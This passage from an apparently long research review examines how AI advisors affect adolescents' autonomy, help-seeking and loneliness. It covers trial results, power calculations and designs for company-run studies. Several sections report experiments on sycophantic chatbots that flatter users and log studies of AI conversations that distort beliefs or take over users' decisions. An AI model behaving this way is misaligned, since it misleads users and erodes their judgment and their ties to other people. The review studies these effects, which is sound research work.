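The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the most relevant to AI advisors, because its participants asked for personal advice repeatedly and the researchers controlled how sycophantic the answers were. They assigned 1,364 American adults to no AI or to one of three AIs: a sycophantic AI that supported their views, a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides, or a challenging AI that questioned their reasoning. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

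Participants usually preferred to ask people close to them for advice rather than the AI. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral AI (d = 0.19). Participants with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). If the four groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence intervals for both values of d run from about 0.05 to 0.35. The effects are probably real but could be anywhere from trivial to moderate.

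The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on how much time participants spent with others (d = −0.03), so any change was in how they felt about other people's company. One possible explanation is that the AI changed their standard of comparison, so a friend who needs ten minutes to understand a problem may seem slow. With the neutral AI, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points.

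The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, and it did not make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral AI did. People who used the sycophantic AI were more certain than those who used the challenging AI, but that may be because being challenged made people less sure. Without the neutral AI for comparison, this difference could have been mistaken for an effect of flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did make adults surer that they were in the right, but the non-sycophantic AI was not always neutral.

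People also reported stronger intentions to follow the sycophantic AI's advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Intentions predict behaviour only weakly, but this finding could matter when a teenager is deciding whether to apologise.

Three weeks is long enough to give some idea of whether effects build up. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and persisted, rather than growing steadily. Participants did feel increasingly understood by the AI, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic AI, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. Other measures taken after each conversation, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. These results don't suggest that the effects would be much larger after six months, but they don't rule it out, especially for a chatbot with memory.

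The paper's main results do not include comparisons with the no-AI group, which completed only the first and last surveys and so missed the weekly questions about advice and social satisfaction. This makes the fall in satisfaction hard to interpret. If people without AI would have averaged 5.5, the sycophantic AI did no harm and the neutral AI helped. If they would have averaged 5.9, both AIs reduced satisfaction, the sycophantic one by twice as much. A company can still use the result to choose between two versions of its chatbot, but a parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all needs a comparison with no AI.

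### Taking AI away

In Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Studies of people giving up Facebook or Instagram have used the same design.

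Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped for 14 days than in the control group. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. People in the 14-day group also reported more social support (0.10) and saw others in person more often (0.18). Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

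These participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and everyday tasks, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. They might therefore have become less lonely because they went back to asking other people for everyday help. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 8% of the answers mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked AI, such as a recipe. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described little or no change.

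Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but daily minutes of use made no difference. We would expect this pattern if AI changes people's habits over months or years. However, the trial didn't randomise when people first opened an account, and those who signed up early may differ in other ways, such as working alone at a computer.

### Did giving up AI increase autonomy?

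Two weeks after the trial ended, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 442 of the participants again. Those who had given up AI for 14 days scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than the control group on both autonomy and competence, and were still less lonely. Neither score had differed significantly between the groups at the end of the 14 days.

The researchers suggest that effects on these needs may take longer to develop. People might need time to get used to making decisions without AI and notice that they can. However, most participants were free to use AI again by then, so it would be a little odd for autonomy to rise only after the restriction ended. They reported using AI less than the control group, which could explain a continuing effect, but the usage records that 326 people shared did not show a significant difference.

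The delay may not be real. If the difference in autonomy were 0.10 at the end of the 14 days and 0.18 two weeks later, only the second might be statistically significant, but the increase could easily be due to chance. To show that the effect was delayed, researchers would have to test whether the difference grew, not just whether it was significant at each point.

Dropout could also have affected the result. In the 14-day group, 76% answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the control group. This may be because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn about $6. If control participants with high autonomy were more likely to drop out, the 14-day group would look better by comparison.

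This could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. About 34 more people in the control group would have had to answer to match the 14-day group's response rate. To remove a difference of 0.18, those 34 would have needed to average about 1.3 standard deviations above the 209 in the control group who did answer, which is a lot. This calculation doesn't cover the possibility that the groups also lost different kinds of people, as may have happened if those who found life without AI most frustrating left the 14-day group.

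The effect of participants' expectations is harder to rule out. Everyone knew how long they had given up AI for, and someone who has managed two weeks without it may feel proud and more in control. That feeling could be real but have little to do with AI, since giving up sugar for two weeks might also produce it. Having the control group give up AI for one day would reduce this problem but not remove it, because one day is much easier.

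There is also a serious possibility that the autonomy result is due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, and after correction for the number of outcomes tested, it was right at the usual threshold for significance. The result for competence was stronger.

Even if the rise was real, the questionnaire measured only how autonomous people felt, not how well they judged advice. The result is a good reason to measure autonomy again some weeks after a trial ends, but weak evidence that AI advisors reduce it.

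### Which results might apply to adolescents?

None of the trials above that lasted for days or weeks recruited school-age adolescents. Trials of AI tutors have included school pupils, but they measured learning rather than the effects of personal advice. The closest experiment on personal advice lasted a single session, and its participants didn't talk to a chatbot.

In Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), *I am here for you*, 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 read two conversations in random order. In both, a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to the group. In one, the chatbot uses a "relational" style, with lines such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it uses a "transparent" style that is supportive but more matter-of-fact, and it points out that AI doesn't have feelings.

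More adolescents preferred the relational chatbot than the transparent one, while parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent one. On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more humanlike (4.0 compared with 3.3), emotionally closer (3.6 compared with 2.8) and more trustworthy (3.95 compared with 3.64). Kim and colleagues describe the two as similarly helpful, although the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than for trust.

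Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent one or liked both. This comparison was not randomised, but it raises the concern that the adolescents who most need help from people may be the most attracted to a chatbot that acts like a friend. In the trial of adults by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, the effects of sycophancy on the main outcomes were no larger for people with weaker social networks.

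Adolescents and adults are probably both attracted to warm, affirming chatbots. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 adults try all three of their AIs, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and they tended to say it understood them best. But the relational chatbot in the adolescent study was affectionate while giving much the same advice as the transparent one, so the adolescents' preference for it doesn't show that they would accept flattery or bad advice.

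The effect on satisfaction with other people could plausibly be larger in adolescents. An adult may have 20 years of evidence that a blunt friend can be a good one, while a 13-year-old has much less experience to weigh against a chatbot that is never impatient. But adolescents also have to see their classmates every day, which gives them more chances to discover that a friend is worth the effort.

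The effect on teenagers' loneliness is harder to predict. Many of the adults who gave up ChatGPT could choose how much company they had, such as whether to spend a lunch break with a chatbot or a colleague. School makes much of that choice for teenagers, so taking away AI might have little effect on how many people they see. It could still change what they tell those people. The adult trials barely measured this, although it may matter more than the amount of company for an adolescent with a serious problem.

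The result on autonomy is the least safe to apply to adolescents. An adult who stops using AI can go back to making decisions the way she did before chatbots existed. A 14-year-old who has used an AI advisor since she was 11 may never have learned to make decisions on her own, so two weeks without it might leave her feeling less capable rather than more.

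## How large and how long must a study be?

Several of the trials described so far were too small to detect a modest effect, and most ended within a few weeks. Researchers can estimate how many adolescents a study needs once they have decided on the smallest effect that would matter. It is harder to say how long the study should run, because nobody yet knows how quickly the effects of AI advice build up.

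### The basic formula

Suppose a trial has two arms, one with an AI advisor and one without, and n adolescents in each. Even if the advisor has no effect, the two averages will differ by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error, which is √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if luck alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The difference must then be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. Estimates from repeated trials would form a bell curve around the true effect, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

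d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

| Effect size (d) | Participants per arm (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many participants. By this formula, the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, with about 90 adults per arm, had 80% power only for effects of roughly 0.42 standard deviations or more.

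### The smallest effect worth detecting

In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) advise medical researchers to choose a difference that matters to patients, doctors or others with a stake in the result. They regard relying only on standard labels, such as 0.2 for a "small" effect, as a last resort. Choosing whatever effect size makes the trial affordable is tempting, but it doesn't ensure that the difference matters to any of these people.

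One alternative is to ask people how large a change they would notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain, who mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel slightly better when their mark changes by about 9 millimetres.

Researchers studying AI advisors could ask parents and school counsellors a similar question. Suppose 60% of adolescents with a serious problem tell an adult, and willingness to tell one follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.10 would lower that share to about 56%, and many counsellors would probably care about those four teenagers in every hundred. Akbulut and colleagues planned their five-day trial of adults to detect an effect of 0.30, which would lower the share in this example to 48%.

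An effect of 0.10 is also realistic. The trials of sycophantic advice and of giving up ChatGPT found effects of about 0.1 to 0.2 in adults, although the Facebook and Instagram experiments found smaller ones.

### A worked design

The table starts with an effect of 0.10 from using an advisor and adjusts the sample for four practical complications.

| Step | Calculation | Pupils per arm |
|---|---|---|
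| Basic formula | 15.7 ÷ 0.10² | 1,570 |
| Baseline correlated 0.6 with the outcome | × 0.64 | 1,005 |
| 70-point difference in use | ÷ 0.49 | 2,050 |
| 25% attrition | ÷ 0.75 | 2,730 |
| Randomising year groups of 120 | × 3.38 | 9,240 |

If researchers measure the outcome before the trial, they can predict part of each pupil's final score, which reduces the random variation. When the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − ρ², which is 0.64 when ρ is 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 is a little optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) found an average of 0.50 in 20 trials of adults, and the correlation was lower when the surveys were further apart. With 0.50, the trial would need about 3,200 pupils per arm instead of 2,730, before allowing for year groups.

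A study needs a larger sample when some pupils don't follow their assignment. Suppose 85% of pupils assigned an advisor use it, and 15% of the others use one anyway. The difference in use is 70 percentage points, so an effect of 0.10 from using the advisor shrinks to a difference of 0.07 between the groups. Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* notes that a 10-point difference in use would require 100 times the sample needed with full compliance. This rule overstates the sample needed if the people who comply are those the treatment affects most. It could understate the sample needed for AI advisors, because the teenagers whom chatbots affect most may be the hardest to keep away from them.

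**Attrition.** If a quarter of pupils leave, the trial has to start with 2,050 ÷ 0.75 pupils per arm.

Pupils in the same year group share teachers, friends and gossip, so their answers are somewhat alike and each extra pupil adds less information. The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between groups. If it is 0.02 and 120 pupils in each group answer the final survey, the study needs 1 + (120 − 1) × 0.02 = 3.38 times as many pupils as it would if their answers were independent.

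With 25% attrition, each year group must start with 160 pupils to end with 120, so the trial needs about 58 year groups per arm, or 116 in total. ISRCTN lists 30 to 36 in total for the IRL trial. If year groups start with 120 pupils and end with 90, the multiplier is 2.78, and the trial needs fewer pupils per arm (about 7,600) but more year groups (64).

An intraclass correlation of 0.02 is plausible for pupils' own answers. Parker, Nunns and colleagues (2025) analysed five British trials of programmes for pupils' mental health and behaviour in *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*. The median correlation for year groups was 0.015, and most correlations for pupils' own reports were below 0.04. At 0.04, the worked trial would need about 15,700 pupils per arm. Teachers' ratings would make a poor main outcome because their correlations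 were as high as 0.25, partly because one teacher often rates a whole class.

Recruiting more year groups helps much more than recruiting more pupils in each. With a correlation of 0.02 between pupils in the same year group, a group of 120 provides as much information as about 36 unrelated pupils, and a group of 240 only as much as about 42.

### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

Comparing the arms as assigned gives the intention-to-treat effect. The Wald estimator converts this into an effect of using the advisor:

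Effect of use = effect of assignment on the outcome ÷ effect of assignment on use

Suppose pupils assigned an advisor score 1.05 points lower than pupils not assigned one on a 100-point scale of willingness to ask an adult for help. If assignment raises the share of pupils who use the advisor by 70 percentage points, the estimated effect of using it is a drop of 1.05 ÷ 0.7 = 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is an effect size (d) of 0.10.

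*Directional AI Advice* (2026) applied the same idea to patients randomly given access to a chatbot. Only 17.1% of them used it, so the estimated effects of using it were about five times those of having access. Using it reduced the chance that a visit ended in a prescription by 27 percentage points.

The Wald estimator requires several assumptions besides random assignment:

- Assignment affects the outcome only through use. This would fail if pupils without an advisor felt left out and became less willing to confide in anyone.
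- Nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, such as a boy who uses a chatbot only because the researchers told him not to.
- One pupil's use doesn't affect another's outcome. Randomising whole year groups makes this more plausible, since most close friends will be in the same arm.

The result applies only to the 70% of pupils in this sample whose use of an advisor depends on their assignment. It excludes the 15% who would use one regardless of assignment, and they may include the most dependent pupils.

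Treating use as yes-or-no can also mislead. If pupils in one arm ask a chatbot for advice every day and those in the other ask once a month, all of them count as users, even though the arms differ a great deal. Researchers could instead divide by the difference in the number of conversations, but they would have to assume that each extra conversation has about the same effect.

The Wald estimator doesn't recover the power lost to non-compliance, because it increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. Comparing only pupils who complied would be worse, because it could introduce a bias that more participants won't remove. Teenagers who manage a year without AI advice may, for example, have had more friends to ask.

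### How many surveys, and when?

A study of change needs at least three surveys, and more if the change may speed up or level off. Suppose Maya's willingness to ask an adult for help falls from 60 in September to 54 in March. If her score typically varies by 5 points for no lasting reason, the difference between two scores will typically vary by about 7, so the fall may mean nothing. A third score of 48 the following September would suggest a steady decline, 54 would suggest a drop that had stopped, and 60 would suggest a bad week in March. With only two surveys, researchers can't tell these possibilities apart, either for one student or for the difference between two study arms.

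In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, the trial of the Flourish app, the difference in positive emotion between the groups grew from 0.23 standard deviations in week 4 to 0.33 in week 6. Chance alone could easily explain that increase. The evidence that the groups were diverging comes from a test using all the surveys, including the first, when the groups were similar. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users only twice. A third survey at six months would have let them measure chatbot use instead of simulating it.

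The best spacing depends on how quickly the effect builds. In the earlier invented example of a teenager who seeks reassurance from a chatbot twice a week, the effect would grow like this:

| Time since the start | 6 weeks | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (d) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

One of the British school trials surveyed pupils at the start and after 6 and 12 months. On that schedule, researchers would miss most of the build-up of this effect, which would seem to have stopped growing. Surveys at all the times in the table would show the build-up. The 12-month survey is still necessary because what teenagers expect of their friends may take much longer to change, and because it falls at the same point in the school year as the first survey.

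Researchers should also keep testing both arms after the restriction ends. Suppose the arm without an advisor gets access after a year, and both arms soon use it equally. If the difference in judgment between them disappears within weeks, it probably depended on current use. If it remains six months later, the year of unequal access probably had a lasting effect.

A difference that closes slowly is harder to interpret, because the new users may be getting worse rather than the old users recovering. A third arm that had the advisor for a year and then lost it would help to show which is happening. All arms need usage logs, since a lasting difference in outcomes could reflect a lasting difference in use.

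### When the wrong people drop out

Recruiting extra pupils can offset the loss of sample size from attrition, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of pupils leave each arm. Suppose a quarter of each arm leaves, and those who leave the advisor arm would have scored 0.4 standard deviations worse than those who leave the other arm. If the true harm were 0.10 standard deviations, the remaining pupils would have the same average score in both arms, and the study would show no harm.

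Equal dropout rates don't rule this out. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, about 10% of participants dropped out after the first session, and the rate did not differ significantly between versions of the chatbot. That is reassuring, but one version could still have lost its most enthusiastic users while another lost its least enthusiastic.

Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Researchers can survey pupils during lessons, pay them for answering even if they broke the rules, and keep surveying those who stop using the advisor. In Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, even the control group gave up the app for a week, partly to make the two groups less likely to drop out at different rates. Researchers should also report how much the missing pupils would have to differ from the rest to overturn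 the result.

### Many outcomes

If a trial tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the advisor affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Allcott and colleagues had 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political. The effect of giving up Instagram on emotional state had a p-value of 0.016 on its own, but after adjusting for the other outcomes it was 0.14 and no longer significant.

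A trial of AI advisors could have three main outcomes, one each for autonomy, help-seeking and belief formation. The simplest correction for testing three outcomes divides the 5% significance threshold by three. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.39 and increases the sample by a third, from 9,240 to about 12,300 pupils per arm.

Researchers should pre-register the study by publishing these outcomes and their planned analyses before they see the results. They can still explore the data, as long as they say so. Allcott and colleagues found a larger effect of Instagram on women aged 18 to 24, but they hadn't planned that comparison, so the result is better treated as an idea to test in another trial.

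### What does a null result rule out?

A null result from a small trial rules out very little. If a trial with 100 teenagers per arm estimates a harm of 0.02 standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 0.26 to a harm of 0.30. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers running trials of social programmes, warns that people may use such a result to end a programme that works. A company might likewise use one to call a harmful AI advisor safe.

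Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. They choose bounds, such as −0.10 and 0.10, then test whether the effect is above the lower bound and below the upper one. Each test allows a 5% chance of error, so this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

If the large trial in the worked design estimated a harm of 0.02 from using the advisor, the 90% interval would run from a benefit of about 0.04 to a harm of 0.08. Researchers could reject an average effect as large as 0.10 in either direction, at least for the pupils whose use depended on their assignment, but they couldn't say that the effect was zero.

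Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates that bounds of ±0.10 require 1,713 participants per arm for 80% power if the true effect is zero, about 9% more than the 1,570 given by the basic formula. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for their bounds could use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for judging safety because it gives smaller trials wider, more lenient bounds. With 100 teenagers per arm, the bounds would be ±0.41, and a fall from 60% to 44% in the share who tell an adult about a serious problem could be counted as negligible.

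## What studies could an AI company run?

A trial of AI advisors may need thousands of adolescents. The largest AI companies have far more adolescent users than that, since ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion users of all ages, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Companies also store users' conversations and can change how the advisor behaves. But their largest published studies have only counted patterns in chat logs.

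### What do chat logs show?

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT used AI classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed a given sign, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. A small group showed the signs more often as the weeks passed. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether the chatbot had caused this or something had happened in those people's lives.

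Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?* An AI model rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over a moral judgment or personal decision to the AI. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users had sent messages that the AI drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

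These ratings mostly describe risk. Only 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had taken on a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true shares are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people, and they count a lost skill only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Even a perfect count could therefore miss a 14-year-old who gets good advice every day and follows it for years without learning to decide for herself.

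Neither study reports separate results for adolescents. OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers in October 2026, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work, but many chats end within five minutes anyway. If 40% would have stopped without a reminder, the reminder accounts for less than 10 percentage points. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random half of eligible conversations.

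The figures also don't measure the "emotional overreliance" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company is trying to study (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). Logs are a poor tool for studying it. If Maya stops asking ChatGPT about her friends, researchers can't tell from her log whether she has learned to handle them herself or now asks elsewhere.

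### Four designs that use chance

A company can learn more by randomising what adolescents get and asking them about their lives outside the chat.

| Design | Unit | Comparison | Outcome | Duration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice style | Consenting adolescent | Two ways of advising | Judgment without AI | 12 months | No group without an advisor |
| Holdout | Account | New setting and older one | Logs and surveys | 1 to 2 years | Users abandon the older setting |
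| Staggered release | School or town | Early and late starters | Talking to adults | Until the last group starts | The comparison group runs out |
| Encouragement | Adolescent | Invited and not invited | Telling a person about a problem | 3 to 6 months | Few accept the invitation |

In a holdout, a small random share of accounts keeps an older setting after everyone else has moved to a new one. A company that gives its advisor a memory of past conversations could leave memory off for 5% of teenage accounts for two years. This would cost little and last long enough for slow effects to appear. But a teenager who hears about the new feature can open a second account, and engineers may neglect the old setting, in which case the study would compare a maintained product with a neglected one. Surveys would also shrink the sample. A holdout from 100,000 teenagers would contain 5,000, and only 500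 would provide answers if one in ten replied.

Companies already release features in stages, though usually too fast to learn much. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections and study tools, on 18 August 2026 and expected to finish within about two weeks, with Australia following on 8 September. A company could look for slow effects by randomly assigning schools or towns to start in September, January or May.

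A staggered release can produce misleading estimates if the feature's effect grows over time. Suppose a feature raises adolescents' willingness to ask an adult for help by 2 points after one term and 5 after two. Town A gets it in September and town B in January. During the spring term, willingness rises by 2 points in B and by another 3 in A. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will conclude that the feature lowered willingness by a point. Researchers should compare each town only with towns that don't have the feature yet.

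When it would be wrong to withhold a feature, a company can encourage a random group of participants to use it. Suppose any teenager can switch on a setting that suggests talking to someone when the same worry keeps coming up. The company invites a random half of the participants to try it, and 30% of them switch it on, compared with 10% of the rest. Comparing the two halves gives the effect of the invitation, which the Wald estimator can convert into the effect of the setting. The conversion fails if the invitation alone prompts some teenagers to talk to their parents, which is quite possible when it mentions talking to someone.

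### A 12-month trial of two advice styles

A company could run a trial to test whether an advisor should answer at once or first ask what the user thinks. Suppose Maya has quarrelled with a friend and asks whether to skip the friend's party. The direct advisor recommends going and gives two reasons. The other asks what she is inclined to do and why, then gives the same recommendation and reasons. Both answer at once when the question is factual or someone is in danger.

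The main technical difficulty is that an advisor that has heard Maya's view may flatter her by agreeing with it. The trial would then measure the effect of agreeing with her as well as the effect of asking for her view. The company could have the model settle on its recommendation before it sees her answer, and change it only if she mentions a new fact, such as that the friend has asked her not to come. Researchers would check a sample of conversations from both arms to see how often the advisor sided with the user.

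The trial would enrol about 4,200 adolescents aged 13 to 17, half in each arm. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.10 on each of three main outcomes if a quarter drop out and first and last scores correlate at 0.5. Losing only a quarter would take real effort. The 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed it. At 0, 3, 6 and 12 months, participants would do the following:

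| Outcome | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Handle a new dilemma without AI | Quality of reasons and best objection, 0 to 10 |
| Help-seeking | Report the past month's most serious problem | Whether they told a person about it |
| Belief formation | Respond to sound and unsound advice | Weight on sound minus weight on unsound |

The dilemma tests participants without AI, so they would do it under supervision with their phones away. The markers wouldn't know which advisor each participant had.

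Suppose both arms average 5.0 on the dilemma at the start. After 12 months the direct arm averages 5.6 and the ask-first arm 5.9, with a standard deviation of 2. The effect size is 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.22, so asking first probably helps a little. If the difference appears at three months and stays the same, the teenagers may only have picked up the habit of stating a view. If the difference keeps growing until month 12, that would be better evidence that practice builds judgment.

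The company couldn't conclude that its advisor improves judgment, because scores might have risen more without an AI advisor. A third group that went without AI advice for a year would settle the question, if enough families agreed and kept to it.

Some teenagers will also tire of being questioned and may take their problems to a rival chatbot. If ask-first users have far fewer conversations, part of any benefit may come from getting less advice. Comparing teenagers by the version they were assigned would still show which version leaves them better off, but not exactly why.

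### Can early results stand in for later ones?

A company won't wait for its 14-year-old users to turn 18 before choosing an advice style, so it will want a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, 2019) proposes combining several surrogates into one index.

Researchers first take an older cohort with both early and late measurements and work out how one predicts the other. Suppose they find:

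Judgment at 18 = 20 + (0.5 × advice-test score at 14) + (4 if the teenager told a person about a problem)

They then apply this formula to the new trial. If the ask-first arm averages 62 on the advice test at three months and 55% of its participants told a person, its predicted judgment at 18 is 20 + 31 + 2.2 = 53.2. If the direct arm averages 60 and 50% told a person, its prediction is 52. The estimated long-term effect is 1.2 points, and they have this estimate years before anyone in the trial turns 18.

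Besides a sound trial, the method requires that the advice style affect judgment at 18 only through the early measures in the index. Those measures must also predict later judgment in the same way for the trial's participants as for the older cohort. If either condition fails, the index can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose that in the older cohort, each extra point of confidence at 14 went with judgment that was 0.3 points better at 18, because competent teenagers had good reason to be confident. If a flattering advisor raised confidence by 5 points, the index would predict a 1.5-point improvement in judgment. But if the flattery also stopped teenagers from examining their reasons, their judgment could actually get worse.

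Users' approval would be an especially risky surrogate for long-run effects. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations did on average.

Athey and her co-authors tested the index on a job-training programme in California, where they could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half. Nobody has a comparable record of how judgment develops in people who have had AI advisors since childhood, so researchers would have to keep following the participants in the first year-long trials to collect the data needed for a reliable index.

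### What simulated users can test

Companies can test an advisor without involving real teenagers, either by giving it thousands of written prompts or by having an AI model play a teenager. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, an outside group, ran more than 4,000 prompts through test accounts before and after the August launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from AI companies.

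Pedro (2026) reports in *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* that, with Study Mode on, the share of assignments ChatGPT completed in full fell from 70% to 18% on an account for a 13-year-old but rose from 0% to 88% on one for a 17-year-old. In response to 201 prompts that called for a referral, ChatGPT suggested a trusted adult 94% of the time, up from 87%, and a crisis hotline 23% of the time, down from 33%. Other changes to ChatGPT over the summer could explain some of these differences.

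Such tests can show that a new version mentions trusted adults more often, but not whether a worried 15-year-old then talks to one. An AI model that plays a 14-year-old for a simulated year can't show this either, because the character changes only in ways the model has learned to write. If the model's training included many stories of teenagers growing dependent on chatbots, the character would probably grow dependent too.

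Simulated users are still useful before a trial, to check that the direct and ask-first advisors differ only as intended. A pilot with people can catch further problems. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a two-day pilot with 119 participants and noticed that the model sometimes made a conversation more emotional, so they changed its instructions before their five-day trial.

### When the model changes halfway through

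Few companies will leave a chatbot unchanged for 12 months. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They couldn't tell whether the new models caused the rise, because the kind of people who sent feedback may also have changed.

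A randomised trial handles this better, as long as both arms get each update on the same day. The comparison stays fair, but an update can change how much the arms differ. Suppose the ask-first advisor asks for the user's view in 80% of eligible conversations and the direct advisor does so in 10%. If an update makes the underlying model ask more questions and the direct advisor's rate rises to 50%, the difference shrinks from 70 percentage points to 30, and the trial may fail to detect a real effect. Freezing the model would prevent this, but teenagers would go without safety fixes and the findings would describe a product no longer in use. It seems better to allow updates, record which version was used in each conversation and rerun the simulated tests after each update, so that engineers can restore the difference between the arms.

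### Consent, age and privacy

Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. For adolescents, that should mean a parent's permission as well as the teenager's own agreement, and a way to leave the study without losing access to the chatbot. A holdout or staggered release also needs consent if its purpose is to find out how a feature changes young people's judgment, even though it could easily be mistaken for the product comparisons that companies routinely run without asking anyone.

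Requiring parental consent will narrow the sample. Few American parents are comfortable with a chatbot giving their teenager emotional support, and teenagers who hide their chats won't ask their parents to sign a consent form. The study will therefore cover families that talk fairly openly about AI, and the effects may be worse in other families.

The company also has to know who is an adolescent. OpenAI moves people into the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. When testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute registered as adults, their accounts never switched to the teen version, even after they told ChatGPT they were 13. Mistaking adults for teenagers also matters. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the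 900 adults. Of the 135 users flagged as teenagers, 45, or a third, would be adults.

The system estimates age partly from when people are active and what they talk about. It may classify a 16-year-old who asks about rent and job contracts as an adult and leave them out of the statistics on teenagers, which would make teenage use look more typical than it is. A trial should instead confirm ages with parents at enrolment.

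To protect privacy, an outside body could hold the list linking accounts to survey answers, so the company would never learn which user had confided in a counsellor and the researchers would never see names. Akbulut and colleagues let participants have all their data permanently deleted once they had learned what the study was about, and a trial with minors should do the same.

### Is it right to randomise a suspected harm?

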